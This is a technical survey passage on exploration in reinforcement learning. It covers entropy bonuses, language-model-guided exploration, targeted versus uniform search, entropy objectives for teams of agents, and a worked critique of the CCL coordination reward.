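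In a gridworld where the agent has to get through a gap in a strip of lava, agents with this value-conditional bonus succeeded in 88.8 percent of attempts after 100,000 steps, compared with 13.9 percent for agents with RE3's ordinary entropy bonus. In a simulated task of opening a door with a robot arm, the new bonus raised the success rate from zero to 85 percent over the same number of steps. On a walking task with frequent rewards, the ordinary bonus made learning markedly slower than no bonus, while the new one made it faster. Each comparison used 16 runs.

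In another gridworld, Kim and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler solution of adjusting the ordinary bonus's weight, but none of the three weights they tested matched the value-conditional bonus. With the largest, the agent failed to solve the task, and with the smallest it learned more slowly than with the middle one. In a version of this gridworld with a fixed map, the agent with the ordinary bonus was still exploring the near side of the crossing after 100,000 steps, although it had reached the goal several times early on.

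The results are good evidence for using value to target exploration once the agent has found a reward. Until then, all states have about the same estimated value, so the method is identical to maximising ordinary state entropy and offers nothing new in a reward-free phase.

An agent with no reward to guide it can still concentrate on the edge of the region it has explored. Park and Lee (2026), in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, detect this edge by comparing how novel the next state would be after each action. They convert these novelty scores into probabilities with a softmax and reward states where the probabilities have low entropy, meaning that some actions lead to much more novel states than others. With four equally novel actions the entropy is 1.39 nats, but if one action scores 3 points more than the others it falls to 0.53. On a simulated walking task with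 sparse rewards, their agent reached an average return of 705.7 over five runs, while the competing methods failed to learn. The sparse-reward tasks favour this approach because the agent earns a reward only by getting far from its starting position.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

A person who sees a robot at a desk would expect most of its tasks to involve the drawer, the buttons or the blocks, and models trained on human text and images can supply similar expectations. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, use GPT-4 in this way before the agent has a task:

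1. An agent explores for 500,000 to a million steps, guided by Plan2Explore, a method that rewards situations in which several learned models disagree about what will happen next.
2. GPT-4 compares pairs of images from this exploration and picks the more interesting one.
3. A small neural network learns to give each image a score that agrees with these choices.
4. A new agent explores with two rewards, one for this interest score and one for disagreement between its models.

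The agent mostly pursues interest until its score is among the highest it has recently seen, and then gives more weight to disagreement. In one dungeon game, it would first go to a key and then try out what it can do there.

SENSEI found and used keys more often than Plan2Explore in two dungeon tasks, and it touched most of the objects on a simulated desk more often. An agent that started from SENSEI's learned model then learned one of the dungeon tasks, fetching a key and unlocking a door, roughly a hundred times faster than PPO, a standard algorithm that learns no model of the environment. Part of that advantage comes from having a model at all, but over ten runs, agents also learned both dungeon tasks faster with SENSEI's model than with Plan2Explore's.

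GPT-4's judgement was less useful without the reward for disagreement. In the other dungeon task, the agent has to open a chest with a key. An agent rewarded only for interest fetched the key, then stayed beside the chest without opening it. Standing there with the key earned a high score at every step, while opening the chest ended the episode. At the desk, the same kind of agent mostly used the objects near its starting position (the buttons, the drawer and one block) and neglected those further away.

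GPT-4 also made mistakes about the images. Sancaktar and colleagues showed it 200,000 pairs of desk scenes from two camera angles, and its answers for the two angles agreed on only 69.7 percent of the pairs. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because they used a different version of GPT-4 for each angle. They kept only the pairs on which the answers agreed. In the dungeon, GPT-4 sometimes mistook the entrance stairs for the exit, so they replaced the entrance stairs with ordinary floor. When they replaced GPT-4 with hand-written rules for what is interesting, the agent interacted with objects more often, which suggests that GPT-4's noisy judgements had reduced these interactions.

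The first round of exploration also limits which states can be scored as interesting. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the robot's arm, which sometimes pushed the sliding cabinet or the upright block. When Sancaktar and colleagues scored these images with their hand-written rules, the new agent concentrated on the same two objects. Data from a method that knew the objects' positions led to a wider range of interactions.

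Another approach is to give the agent hints without changing its reward. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) adds a language model's suggestions to the agent's observations. In a gridworld where the agent has to go to a given object, agents with hints reached 50 percent success after 120,000 frames, compared with 1.08 million without them, even though only 76 percent of 30 sampled hints were based on a correct interpretation of the situation. The agent can learn not to follow a hint, so a bad hint does less harm than a reward for the wrong behaviour.

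Language models can also choose where an agent should resume exploring. Go-Explore is a family of methods that store states the agent has reached, return to one of them and explore from there. The original versions choose the stored state uniformly at random, by how rarely the agent has visited it, or by rules written for the particular game. A later version uses a language model to pick the most promising state. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) criticises this approach because "promising" has no clear definition, and proposes estimating a state's value explicitly.

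Recognising a good target is also a different skill from searching systematically. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models could find a hidden reward in a five-by-five grid. The models often went back to cells they had already searched, and explicitly telling them to use their record of past positions only partly helped. GPT-4o played Atari games from images without any training. It scored 500 in *Gravitar*, where a standard learning agent scored 199 after 2.5 million steps, but −1,000 in *Private Eye*, where the learning agent scored 125. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The games do show that a model that gives useful guidance in one environment may not do so in another.

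### The cost of a wrong target

The main objection to targeted coverage is that a wrong target can hide the goal for good. The worst-case argument for uniform coverage avoids this risk by assuming nothing about where the goal is. In the 1,000-cell problem, one can calculate how wrong the designer has to be before targeting does more harm than good. Suppose the designer believes that the goal is in the set of 50 with probability 0.9, but the true probability is w. The average number of draws is then:

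| | w = 0.9 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Square root | 271 | 863 | 1,530 |
| Proportional | 1,000 | 4,778 | 9,028 |

At w = 0.05 the set is no more likely to hold the goal than any other 50 cells. The square-root rule then takes about one and a half times as long as uniform search, and proportional search nine times as long. More generally, if a searcher gives the set a share x of the draws, the average is

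50w/x + 950(1 − w)/(1 − x),

which equals 1,000 when w = x. Favouring the set therefore beats uniform search only if the true probability is higher than the set's share of the draws. The square-root rule pays off as long as that probability is above 41 percent, whereas proportional search pays off only if it is above 90 percent, meaning that the designer was too cautious.

The usual reply to the objection is to keep a minimum share of uniform search. If a share u of the draws is uniform, no goal takes more than 1,000/u draws on average, however bad the target is. But a small share may not be enough. With 10 percent of draws uniform and 90 percent in the set, a goal outside the set takes 10,000 draws on average, and the overall average at w = 0.9 is 1,050, slightly worse than uniform search. With half of the draws uniform, these averages fall to 2,000 and 286. The best uniform share is 62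 percent, which gives exactly the square-root shares. So even a designer who is 90 percent sure that the goal is in the set does best by making most draws uniformly.

An agent can keep such a reserve by choosing at the start of each episode between a targeted policy and one that maximises state entropy. If it chooses each policy half the time, it needs at most twice as many episodes on average as the better policy would need alone. This holds for every goal, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance which policy is better. The guarantee is limited by the entropy-maximising policy, which may itself rarely reach some states.

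Another option is to fade out the guidance. In *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model's suggestions influence the agent early in training, but their effect becomes negligible once the agent's policy is better than the guidance. This prevents bad advice from permanently distorting the policy, but the agent may still never find a goal that the advice led it away from, so it still needs to reserve some broad exploration.

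Uniform search also has an advantage when there may be no goal, because the searcher has to decide when to give up. Cohen and Shenker study this problem for requests for files that the network cannot find. They set a minimum share for each file so that a search of limited length will probably find it, and show that uniform shares allow the shortest limit. In the 1,000-cell problem, a searcher who wants at least a 95 percent chance of finding the goal wherever it is needs about 3,000 draws under uniform search, 4,800 under the square-root rule and 28,500 under proportional search. If more than roughly three in ten searches have no goal, uniform search takes fewer draws overall than the square-root rule, even when the designer's probabilities are correct.

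## Teams of agents: whose entropy should be maximised

A single agent has only one state distribution for a designer to make even, but a team has several. The designer can ask the team to spread over all combinations of positions, ask each agent to spread over its own states, or ask only that the agents together cover the state space. These goals can lead to very different behaviour. The first is often the least useful in large teams and short episodes, although it seems the natural extension of Hazan and colleagues' objective to teams.

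### Three entropies and one identity

Let d(s₁, …, sₙ) be the state distribution of a team of n agents, where sᵢ is the state of agent i. Joint entropy H(S) is the entropy of this distribution. Summing d over the states of all the other agents gives agent i's own distribution dᵢ, and the entropy of dᵢ is the per-agent entropy H(Sᵢ). If all agents share the same set of possible states, one can also average their distributions:

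d̃(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ(x).

The entropy of this average is the mixture entropy. It measures how evenly the team spreads its visits, regardless of which agent makes them and when.

The sum of the per-agent entropies differs from the joint entropy by a single quantity. If the agents' states were independent, the joint distribution would be the product of their separate distributions. Total correlation, C, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the actual joint distribution from that product:

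C = Σₛ d(s) ln [d(s)/(d₁(s₁) × … × dₙ(sₙ))].

The logarithm of the fraction equals ln d(s) minus the sum of all the ln dᵢ(sᵢ). Averaging the first part over d gives −H(S), and averaging the second part, with its minus sign, gives the sum of the per-agent entropies. Therefore C = Σᵢ H(Sᵢ) − H(S), or

H(S) = Σᵢ H(Sᵢ) − C.

C is a divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the agents' states are independent. For two agents, C is the mutual information between their states. A team can thus raise its joint entropy if each agent spreads its own visits more evenly or if the agents' states become less dependent on each other. If nothing in the environment makes the agents' states depend on each other, the team with the highest possible joint entropy has C = 0.

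Maximising joint entropy removes only the dependence that agents can avoid, and sometimes the environment makes some dependence unavoidable. Suppose two agents on a ring of 20 cells hold a short rope and can never be more than one cell apart. They have 60 possible joint states instead of 400, so their joint entropy is at most ln 60 = 4.094 nats. At that maximum, each agent still covers the ring evenly, with an entropy of 2.996 nats, and the total correlation is 5.991 − 4.094 = 1.897 nats.

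Total correlation also doesn't prove teamwork. The state distribution averages over time, so if two agents leave cell 0 of a corridor together and both walk right, always sharing a cell, their positions are correlated even if neither can detect the other. Conversely, agents that choose their actions separately can coordinate well if each responds to the current state. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) studies games in which an agent's utility can depend on the whole state distribution. In one experiment, two agents had to pass through a narrow doorway to a joint goal, with an entropy bonus that faded towards zero during the computation. In the solution, one agent takes the centre position while the other steps aside, although their policies are separate. Each agent's utility was 24.5, and the exploitability, a measure of what agents could gain by changing their own policies alone, was 1.7.

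### Three agents and twenty cells

The drawback of independence is clearest in a task that requires agents to meet. Three agents move among 20 cells, and the team earns a reward only when all three are in cell 0. In the first team, the agents move independently and each covers the cells evenly. In the second, the agents always move together and cover the cells evenly as a group. In the third, the cells form a ring and the agents keep a fixed formation, with the second agent always 7 cells ahead of the first and the third agent 14 cells ahead of the first.

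| | Independent | Together | Fixed formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each agent | 2.996 | 2.996 | 2.996 |
| Mixture entropy | 2.996 | 2.996 | 2.996 |
| Total correlation | 0 | 5.991 | 5.991 |
| Joint entropy | 8.987 | 2.996 | 2.996 |
| All three agents in cell 0 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 20 | never |
| One agent in each of cells 0, 7 and 14 | 1 in 1,333 | never | 1 in 20 |

The team that moves together finds the meeting reward 400 times as often as the independent team, but its joint entropy is only a third as high, so maximising joint entropy would favour the wrong team for this task. Per-agent entropy and mixture entropy are each the same for both teams.

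The last row reverses the result. If the task requires one agent in each of three separate cells, the team that moves together always fails, and the independent team succeeds once in 1,333 steps. That probability is six times the chance of a single joint state, because any agent may take any of the three cells. The team in formation does far better, although it has the same total correlation as the team that moves together. A high total correlation therefore helps only if the agents depend on each other in the way the task requires.

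The worst-case argument for uniform coverage also applies to joint states. Only a team that visits all 8,000 of them equally often keeps its worst case at 8,000 draws on average. The other two teams each visit only 20 joint states and never find a goal anywhere else. But this protection takes many more steps as the team grows. *Convex Markov Games* points out that agents that explore the whole state space of the repeated prisoner's dilemma must also visit joint cooperation. The state there is the pair of previous moves, so there are only four states, and a pair that explores evenly cooperates a quarter of the time. With three agents and 20 cells, the agents all share a cell once in 400 steps on average, and with five agents once in 160,000.

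A designer who suspects that meeting will matter can use the square-root rule for searching without a memory. Suppose the reward is equally likely to require a meeting in one of the 20 cells or to require one of the other 7,980 joint states. The team then spends about 4.8 percent of its time in meetings under the rule, compared with 0.25 percent for the independent team. If the team could draw joint states at will, it would find a meeting reward in about 420 draws on average instead of 8,000, and any other reward in about 8,380 instead of 8,000. Its joint entropy would fall only from 8.99 to 8.89 nats. So a team can prepare much better for cooperation with little loss of coverage, but maximising joint entropy does not reward this. The CCL reward of Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer is designed to favour joint states in which the agents' observations depend on each other.

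### Dividing the territory

Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Task-Agnostic Exploration*, compare the three entropies as goals for a team that doesn't yet have a task. Their published version, *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recommends mixture entropy as an excellent compromise between tractability and performance. The case for it begins with the formula

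H(d̃) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(dᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ D(dᵢ‖d̃).

The first term is the average per-agent entropy, and the second is higher when the agents go to different places. If two agents each cover a different half of the 20 cells uniformly, each has an entropy of ln 10 = 2.303 nats. Their distributions each diverge from the average by ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so the mixture entropy is 2.996 nats, the maximum. Neither agent has to cover every cell if the other covers the rest. Zamboni and colleagues call this clustering.

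*Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) derives a similar split for a set of policies with a task reward. Each policy can be trained on its own objective, which combines the reward, the policy's action entropy and its divergence from the rest of the mixture. These objectives are not fully separate, because calculating the divergence requires every policy to share its experience with the others.

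For any given team policy, Zamboni and colleagues also prove that the three entropies have a fixed order:

H(S)/n ≤ average H(Sᵢ) ≤ H(d̃) ≤ largest H(Sᵢ) + ln n ≤ H(S) + ln n.

The first step holds because total correlation is never negative. The second follows from the formula for mixture entropy, because divergences are never negative. The third holds because the average divergence from the mixture cannot exceed ln n. The fourth holds because the team's joint state has at least as much entropy as any one agent's state.

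Zamboni and colleagues conclude that mixture entropy is a rather good lower bound on joint entropy, because it can exceed joint entropy by at most ln n. The bound is correct but loose. In the example with three agents, a mixture entropy of 2.996 nats guarantees a joint entropy of only 2.996 − 1.099 = 1.897 nats, while the maximum is 8.987. The team whose agents move independently and the team whose agents move together are both well above that minimum.

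Mixture entropy depends only on the agents' separate distributions, so it does not measure whether two agents were ever in the same place at the same time. It can encourage agents to divide up the work, but it gives them no direct incentive to meet. Shared goals and rewards for influencing a teammate provide that incentive more directly. In short episodes, mixture entropy can discourage meeting. Three agents that move together for seven steps visit at most 7 cells, so their mixture entropy for that episode is at most 1.95 nats. If they split up, they could visit all 20 cells and reach 2.98 nats.

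Mixture entropy also requires states to be comparable across agents. Zamboni and colleagues assume a common set of states and suggest padding the agents' states if they differ. But if a drone and a submarine never share a state, their state distributions don't overlap, so the divergence term is always ln 2. Maximising mixture entropy is then the same as maximising the average per-agent entropy, and the agents no longer have an incentive to divide the territory.

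### Coverage in a handful of episodes

Zamboni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a team's entropy score over K recorded episodes differs from its long-run score by at most

L T √(2M ln(2T/δ)/K).

T is the length of an episode, and L limits how fast the score can change as the distribution changes. If each agent has m possible states, M is mⁿ for joint entropy, m for per-agent entropy and m/n for mixture entropy. Joint entropy has the worst bound because the team must estimate a share for every combination of states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. For 20 cells, the number of episodes joint entropy needs to match the guarantee of the other two grows as follows.

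| Agents | Joint states | Episodes relative to per-agent entropy | Episodes relative to mixture entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20 times as many | 40 times as many |
| 3 | 8,000 | 400 times as many | 1,200 times as many |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 160,000 times as many | 800,000 times as many |

The bounds are useful for comparing objectives but not for predicting the size of the error. For two agents with 100 states each, one 50-step episode, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the joint bound is about 19,500, although the joint entropy cannot exceed 9.21 nats. The mixture bound of about 1,380 is no more informative. Shannon entropy also violates the theorem's assumption, because its rate of change is unbounded as a state's share of visits approaches zero. It needs a correction such as the constant that Hazan and colleagues add inside the logarithm.

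The advantage of mixture entropy in larger teams also depends on the agents spreading out independently. The proof treats the positions of n agents in K episodes as nK independent samples, so the advantage can vanish when agents coordinate closely. For example, three agents that always stand in the same cell have the same mixture distribution as a single agent and provide only one independent position at each step, so the extra agents don't make the estimate more reliable.

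Optimising the long-run objectives is easier, at least in theory. If every agent sees the full joint state and knows the exact gradient of the objective, the agents can update their policies separately and still approach the highest joint or mixture entropy. After k updates, the remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/(k + 1). Agents that see only their own state don't meet these conditions. Even when the conditions hold, the long-run optimum may do badly in a single episode.

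For single episodes, Zamboni and colleagues propose Trust Region Pure Exploration (TRPE). The agents run several episodes together, and the algorithm scores each episode by its joint, per-agent or mixture entropy. Each agent then adjusts its own policy to make high-scoring episodes more likely. As in the single-agent method MEPOL, each agent reuses the recorded episodes until its policy has moved a set distance from the old one.

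The limit on distance matters because the algorithm weights each episode by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions. If an agent took an action with probability 0.5 at every step and the new policy raises this to 0.55, each step multiplies the weight by 1.1. Over 50 steps the weight grows to about 117, and a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Each agent can do these calculations separately, but for joint and mixture entropy it needs a score that depends on where its teammates went.

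### The secret room

Zamboni and colleagues tested the algorithm on the secret room, a well-known problem for exploring teams. Two agents start in the same room of a 10-by-10 grid, and a door separates them from a second room. The door is open only while an agent is on or next to one of two switches, one in each room. One agent must hold the door open before the other can explore the second room. Each agent chooses its actions using only its own state and the door's, without seeing where its teammate is. In earlier work on this task, agents could use the full state.

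Zamboni and colleagues first trained the team without a reward in 50-step episodes. They ran 10,000 rounds of ten episodes each and repeated the training with four random seeds. Agents that maximised joint or per-agent entropy achieved good joint entropy but poor mixture entropy, while those that maximised mixture entropy did well on both. Maps of their visits showed that agents with the mixture objective divided up the space. Agents with the joint objective reached a high entropy without covering the grid evenly, and those with the per-agent objective concentrated on a restricted area.

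A team can have a high joint entropy without exploring together. An episode of 50 steps contains at most 50 different joint states, so its joint entropy cannot exceed ln 50 = 3.912 nats. If each room has 50 cells, two agents in the first room can form 2,500 combinations of positions, far more than they can visit in 50 steps, so opening the door does not raise the maximum.

The agents needn't even explore the first room. If one walks around a loop of 8 cells and the other around a separate loop of 14, the same combination of positions comes back only after 56 steps, so all 50 joint states in the episode are different.

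| Behaviour in one 50-step episode | Joint entropy | Average per-agent entropy | Mixture entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops of 8 and 14 cells | 3.91 | 2.35 | 3.05 |
| Both agents cover the first room | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Each agent covers a different room | 3.91 | 3.91 | 4.61 |

The table counts only positions, and its last row ignores the time needed to open the door and walk through it. Joint entropy has the same value in all three cases, although the agents visit 22 cells in the first and 100 in the last. Only mixture entropy rewards the team for using the second room. Making episodes somewhat longer doesn't help the joint objective much, because two agents could keep finding new combinations of positions in the first room for 2,500 steps.

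The per-agent objective has a different weakness, which is that an agent receives no credit for its teammate's discoveries. An agent can reach its own 50-step maximum of 3.91 nats by visiting every cell of the first room once. If it instead waits on the switch for ten steps and visits 40 other cells, its entropy falls to 3.45 nats, even though the wait may let the team's mixture entropy rise from 3.91 to as much as 4.37 nats. Zamboni and colleagues had predicted this problem, since coordinated exploration may require one agent to do worse so that the team can do better.

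Zamboni and colleagues then added a reward of 100 for both agents when the team reached the far corner of the second room. They used the practised policies as starting points for an ordinary learning algorithm. In 150-step episodes, teams that had practised with the mixture objective learned faster than teams that started from random behaviour, while practice with the joint objective made no substantial difference. In 50-step episodes, practice with the mixture objective led to faster learning and better final performance, and practice with the per-agent objective was worse than no practice.

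Per-agent practice probably did harm because it had produced almost deterministic policies. An agent can cover its own room evenly by following one fixed route, so its state entropy is high while its action entropy is very low. If that route doesn't lead to the reward, the agent rarely tries anything else. An agent that gives each necessary action a probability of 1 percent would take five such actions in a row once in ten billion attempts. Zamboni and colleagues offer this explanation cautiously, and it suggests that the objective was only part of the problem. Keeping some action entropy during practice might have prevented the damage, but they did not test this.

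### An arm with two agents

The second test was a simulated arm with two joints, each controlled by a separate agent that saw only its own joint's angle. The agents could not divide the space to explore between them, because the position of the arm's tip depended on both angles. The goal was a randomly chosen far point at the edge of the arm's reach. The team earned a reward of 1 when the tip came within 0.05 of the goal, but the agents could not observe the tip's position.

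Before any training on the task, teams that had practised with the joint or mixture objective did about as well as the ordinary learning algorithm did after 20,000 samples, but teams that had practised with the per-agent objective did not. Results with the joint objective varied widely, and the worst were no better than those of random starting policies. The mixture objective gave more consistent results.

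This result is harder to explain than the one in the secret room. The task depends on combinations of angles, which joint entropy measures directly, whereas mixture entropy averages the angles of a shoulder and an elbow as though they were the same kind of state. Mixture entropy may have produced better results more because the algorithm can estimate and raise it reliably than because it is the right goal. The experiments also used only two agents and four runs per setting, so they can't show how the methods compare in large teams, where the theory predicts the greatest difference.

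The secret room also favours mixture entropy, because one agent has to stay behind while the other goes ahead. Neither environment required several agents to gather in one place. Zamboni and colleagues found that the choice of objective mattered less with longer episodes, which made the task easier. Their evidence is strongest for short episodes in which the team must split up.

### When per-agent entropy is enough

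Per-agent practice did harm in the secret room, but rewarding each agent for its own variety has worked well in other teams. The successful methods also use the team's reward, so the agents don't have to learn to cooperate from entropy alone. Individual coverage can still make the first success much more likely. In the sixteen-cell corridor, two independent agents that cover the cells evenly are both in cell 15 at one step in 256, compared with about one chance in 70,000 after 30 random moves. A pair that moves together would be there at one step in 16, but for many tasks one in 256 is enough for the agents to start learning from the reward.

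Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Motivated Multi-Agent Exploration*, argue that agents should explore individually because the joint state space is too large to explore efficiently. They tested their method, SMMAE, on simulated battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit and the team shares a reward. The units have to fight together, and a team that settles too early on an easy form of cooperation can get stuck with it.

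Zhang and colleagues first ran a simpler experiment on two of the hardest battles, eight units against nine and six against eight. Almost all existing methods failed to win these within 2 million steps. Two older algorithms, QMIX and VDN, improved greatly and could win once the researchers changed how often agents took random actions late in training. This is good evidence that the teams had explored too little, but the change was to random actions, so it doesn't show that too little state entropy was the problem.

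SMMAE gives every agent a second policy, which maximises the entropy of the agent's own observations. At each step, agent i follows this second policy with probability αᵢ and the team policy otherwise. A fixed probability is hard to choose, because individual exploration interrupts teamwork. In a team of eight, all the agents follow the team policy at one step in ten when α = 0.25, and at two steps in three when α = 0.05.

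SMMAE therefore adjusts each agent's probability of exploring, α, during training. A neural network predicts each agent's action from what its teammates observe. An accurate prediction means that the agent's actions depend strongly on the team's situation, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of established cooperation, so α rises in small steps up to a limit. If the prediction is poor, α drops straight to its minimum so that the agent learns to cooperate before exploring further.

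With SMMAE, teams reached task-related states more efficiently and learned better in highly cooperative battles. In addition to per-agent entropy, the method uses a measure of the dependence between agents to determine when they may explore separately, and the team's reward to determine which joint behaviours are worth keeping. The results therefore support individual exploration as one part of a cooperative method.

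Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, use per-agent entropy where random actions could be dangerous. Their agents must complete a task while keeping unsafe events, such as collisions, below a limit. These limits discourage exploration, and the usual remedy, rewarding action entropy, makes individual decisions more random, which can cause more violations. Their method, E2C, instead rewards each agent for observations that are rare among those it has made in the current episode. It measures rarity by counting similar observations or with a nearest-neighbour estimate.

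The safety limit enters as a penalty,

λ(J − l),

where J is the expected cost and l is the limit. The weight λ grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks towards zero once it is below. The designer can set a separate limit for each agent or one for the whole team. A team limit suits events like collisions, where two agents cause the problem together, but the algorithm must then estimate costs from everyone's observations and actions. Those estimates become harder as the team grows, much as joint entropy does. In E2C, safety can thus be a team goal even though exploration remains an individual one.

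Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues tested E2C in six environments. These included exploration by a team of rovers, three coordination tasks with simple moving particles, and two tasks in which agents had to move a simulated robot. E2C performed the tasks at least as well as the methods they compared it with, including those without safety limits, and reduced unsafe behaviour by up to half. It also learned rewarding behaviour in complex coordination tasks where earlier methods with safety limits failed.

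In all of these environments, the agents could pursue a task reward while they explored, so an agent that found a useful position could learn from the team's reward whether its teammates needed to be there too. In the secret room's reward-free phase, an agent with the per-agent objective had no such signal, and holding the door open only lowered its score.

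## Rewarding coordinated observations: the counterfactual conditional likelihood method

Maximising entropy doesn't directly reward a team for having several agents in the right place at the same time. Aydeniz (2025), in *Learning Diverse Multiagent Behaviors*, gives the example of two rovers on Mars that must collect samples from the same rock. If each rover picks a different rock, both may do well individually while the team fails. Aydeniz's earlier methods rewarded each agent for covering its own observations, because the space of joint observations was too large. The next step, according to the same paper, would be to limit the search to the part of the joint state space where agents collaborate.

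The CCL reward pursues this aim by targeting the coordinated region, the joint states in which the agents' observations depend strongly on each other. Aydeniz and colleagues reject joint entropy as a reward because it is hard to estimate for large teams and because each agent's contribution to it is hard to determine. The distribution of joint observations also keeps shifting because all the agents are learning at once.

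They also want to stop agents from unknowingly exploring the same places. These two aims can conflict, because three agents that always move together have strongly dependent observations but all visit the same places. A reward that serves both aims has to distinguish useful dependence from duplication.

### The reward as a formula

For agent i, Aydeniz and colleagues define the reward as

ln p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − ln p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ).

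Here oᵢ is the agent's current observation, õᵢ is its observation one step earlier, and o₋ᵢ is the current observations of all its teammates. The first term measures how likely the agent's current observation is, given what its teammates observe. The second measures the same for the earlier observation. The comparison is counterfactual because the earlier observation stands in for what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

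Suppose two rovers, A and B, can each be at a rock or at the base, and their last 40 steps were as follows.

| | B at the rock | B at the base |
|---|---|---|
| A at the rock | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| A at the base | 2 steps | 30 steps |

If B is at the rock and A moves there from the base, A's new position has a likelihood of 6/8 and its old one 2/8, so the reward is ln 3, or 1.10. If A makes the same move while B is at the base, the likelihoods are 2/32 and 30/32, and the reward is −2.71. The formula rewards A for matching B's position. If the two rovers' positions were independent, gains and losses would cancel over a long run. An agent whose observation doesn't change receives zero reward.

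The old observation only approximates what an agent would observe if it did nothing. If a teammate drives past within a parked rover's sensor range, the parked rover's observation changes even though it did nothing. The formula then rewards or penalises the parked rover for its teammate's movement.

### From the formula to a number

Sensor readings are continuous, so the likelihoods have to come from nearest neighbours. The algorithm works as follows at every step:

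1. Pass each agent's observation through a fixed neural network with random weights, which turns it into a code of four numbers.
2. Join the codes of all agents into one list, the joint embedding. For five agents it has 20 numbers.
3. For each agent, make a counterfactual copy of this list. Replace the agent's own four numbers with the code of its previous observation and leave its teammates' numbers as they are.
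4. Keep a memory of the joint embeddings from the episode. Find the distance from the actual list to its k-th nearest neighbour in the memory, do the same for the counterfactual list, and take the larger distance as a shared radius.
5. Now compare only the agent's own codes. Count how many of its past codes lie within the radius of its current code (n) and how many lie within the radius of its previous code (m).
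6. Compute ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, a close relative of the logarithm. For whole numbers, ψ(n + 1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus 0.577.
7. Reverse the sign of the result and apply the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive.
8. Reduce any value above 5 to 5.

The distance between two lists is the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. Aydeniz and colleagues average the result over k = 3, 5 and 7 to make it less sensitive to the choice of k.

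For a single value of k, the last steps give these results:

| Past codes near the current one | Past codes near the previous one | Raw value | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | −1.329 | 1.564 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.329 | 0.235 |

In the first row, ψ(3) is 0.923 and ψ(10) is 2.252, so the raw value is −1.329. Reversing the sign gives 1.329, and ln(1 + e^1.329) is 1.564.

The cap of 5 has no effect if the memory covers a single episode. No episode in the experiments is longer than 80 steps, and even if one count were 0 and the other 80, the final reward would be 4.97.

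The random encoder avoids a problem from the same laboratory's earlier work. *Novelty Seeking Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2023) tested a novelty reward whose encoder trained alongside the agents. The reward worked well when one rover could complete a task alone, but failed when several had to act together. A fixed random encoder, like the one in RE3, at least keeps the distance measure stable while the teammates learn.

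The shared radius comes from *Estimating Mutual Information* by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. One can measure how strongly two quantities depend on each other by estimating their separate entropies and their joint entropy. If each estimate uses its own neighbourhood size, the errors differ and don't cancel. Kraskov and colleagues therefore find the distance to the k-th neighbour in the joint space and reuse it when they count neighbours of each quantity separately.

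### What the printed steps reward

These steps do not seem to estimate the formula. The reading below is an inference from the algorithm that Aydeniz and colleagues print, as they do not describe their reward this way.

The first problem is the count in step 5. In the method of Kraskov and colleagues, counting neighbours of one quantity estimates how common that quantity is by itself. If x is the agent's code, y is the list of its teammates' codes, N is the number of samples and w is twice the radius, then

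ln p(x) ≈ ψ(nₓ + 1) − ψ(N) − 4 ln w,

where nₓ is the number of neighbours of x and 4 is the length of the agent's code. The likelihood of x given y is the joint density divided by the density of y, which gives

ln p(x | y) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(n_y + 1) − 4 ln w.

This second estimate uses the joint neighbours and the teammates' neighbours, but not the agent's own count, nₓ. In the CCL reward, the teammates' current observations are the same in both terms, so their count would cancel. The reward would then compare how many joint embeddings lie near the actual list with how many lie near the counterfactual one. Step 5 instead compares the agent's own counts. With a shared radius, their difference estimates ln p(oᵢ) − ln p(õᵢ), which doesn't depend on where the teammates are.

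The second problem is the reversed sign in step 7. Aydeniz and colleagues write that an agent should earn more when its actual observation fits the team's behaviour better than the counterfactual one does. With the sign reversed, the agent earns more when its actual observation is the rarer of the two. The minus sign appears in both their description and their algorithm, so it is probably not a misprint. They say the transformation gives stable, positive rewards, but softplus would give positive rewards without the minus sign.

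The two-rover example shows the combined effect. Suppose the codes for the rock and the base are equally far apart for both rovers. A and B were in different places in only a few steps, so the shared radius is the distance between the rock and the base for every k. A's own past then contains 8 neighbours at the rock and 32 at the base, wherever B is.

| A's move | Position of B | Value of the formula | Final reward |
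|---|---|---|---|
| Base to rock | Rock | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| Base to rock | Base | −2.71 | 1.57 |
| Rock to base | Rock | −1.10 | 0.23 |
| Rock to base | Base | 2.71 | 0.23 |

A gets the same reward for joining B at the rock as for going there alone, because A has rarely been at the rock. Correcting the count without removing the minus sign would be worse, because A would then get 0.29 for joining B at the rock and 1.39 for leaving B there.

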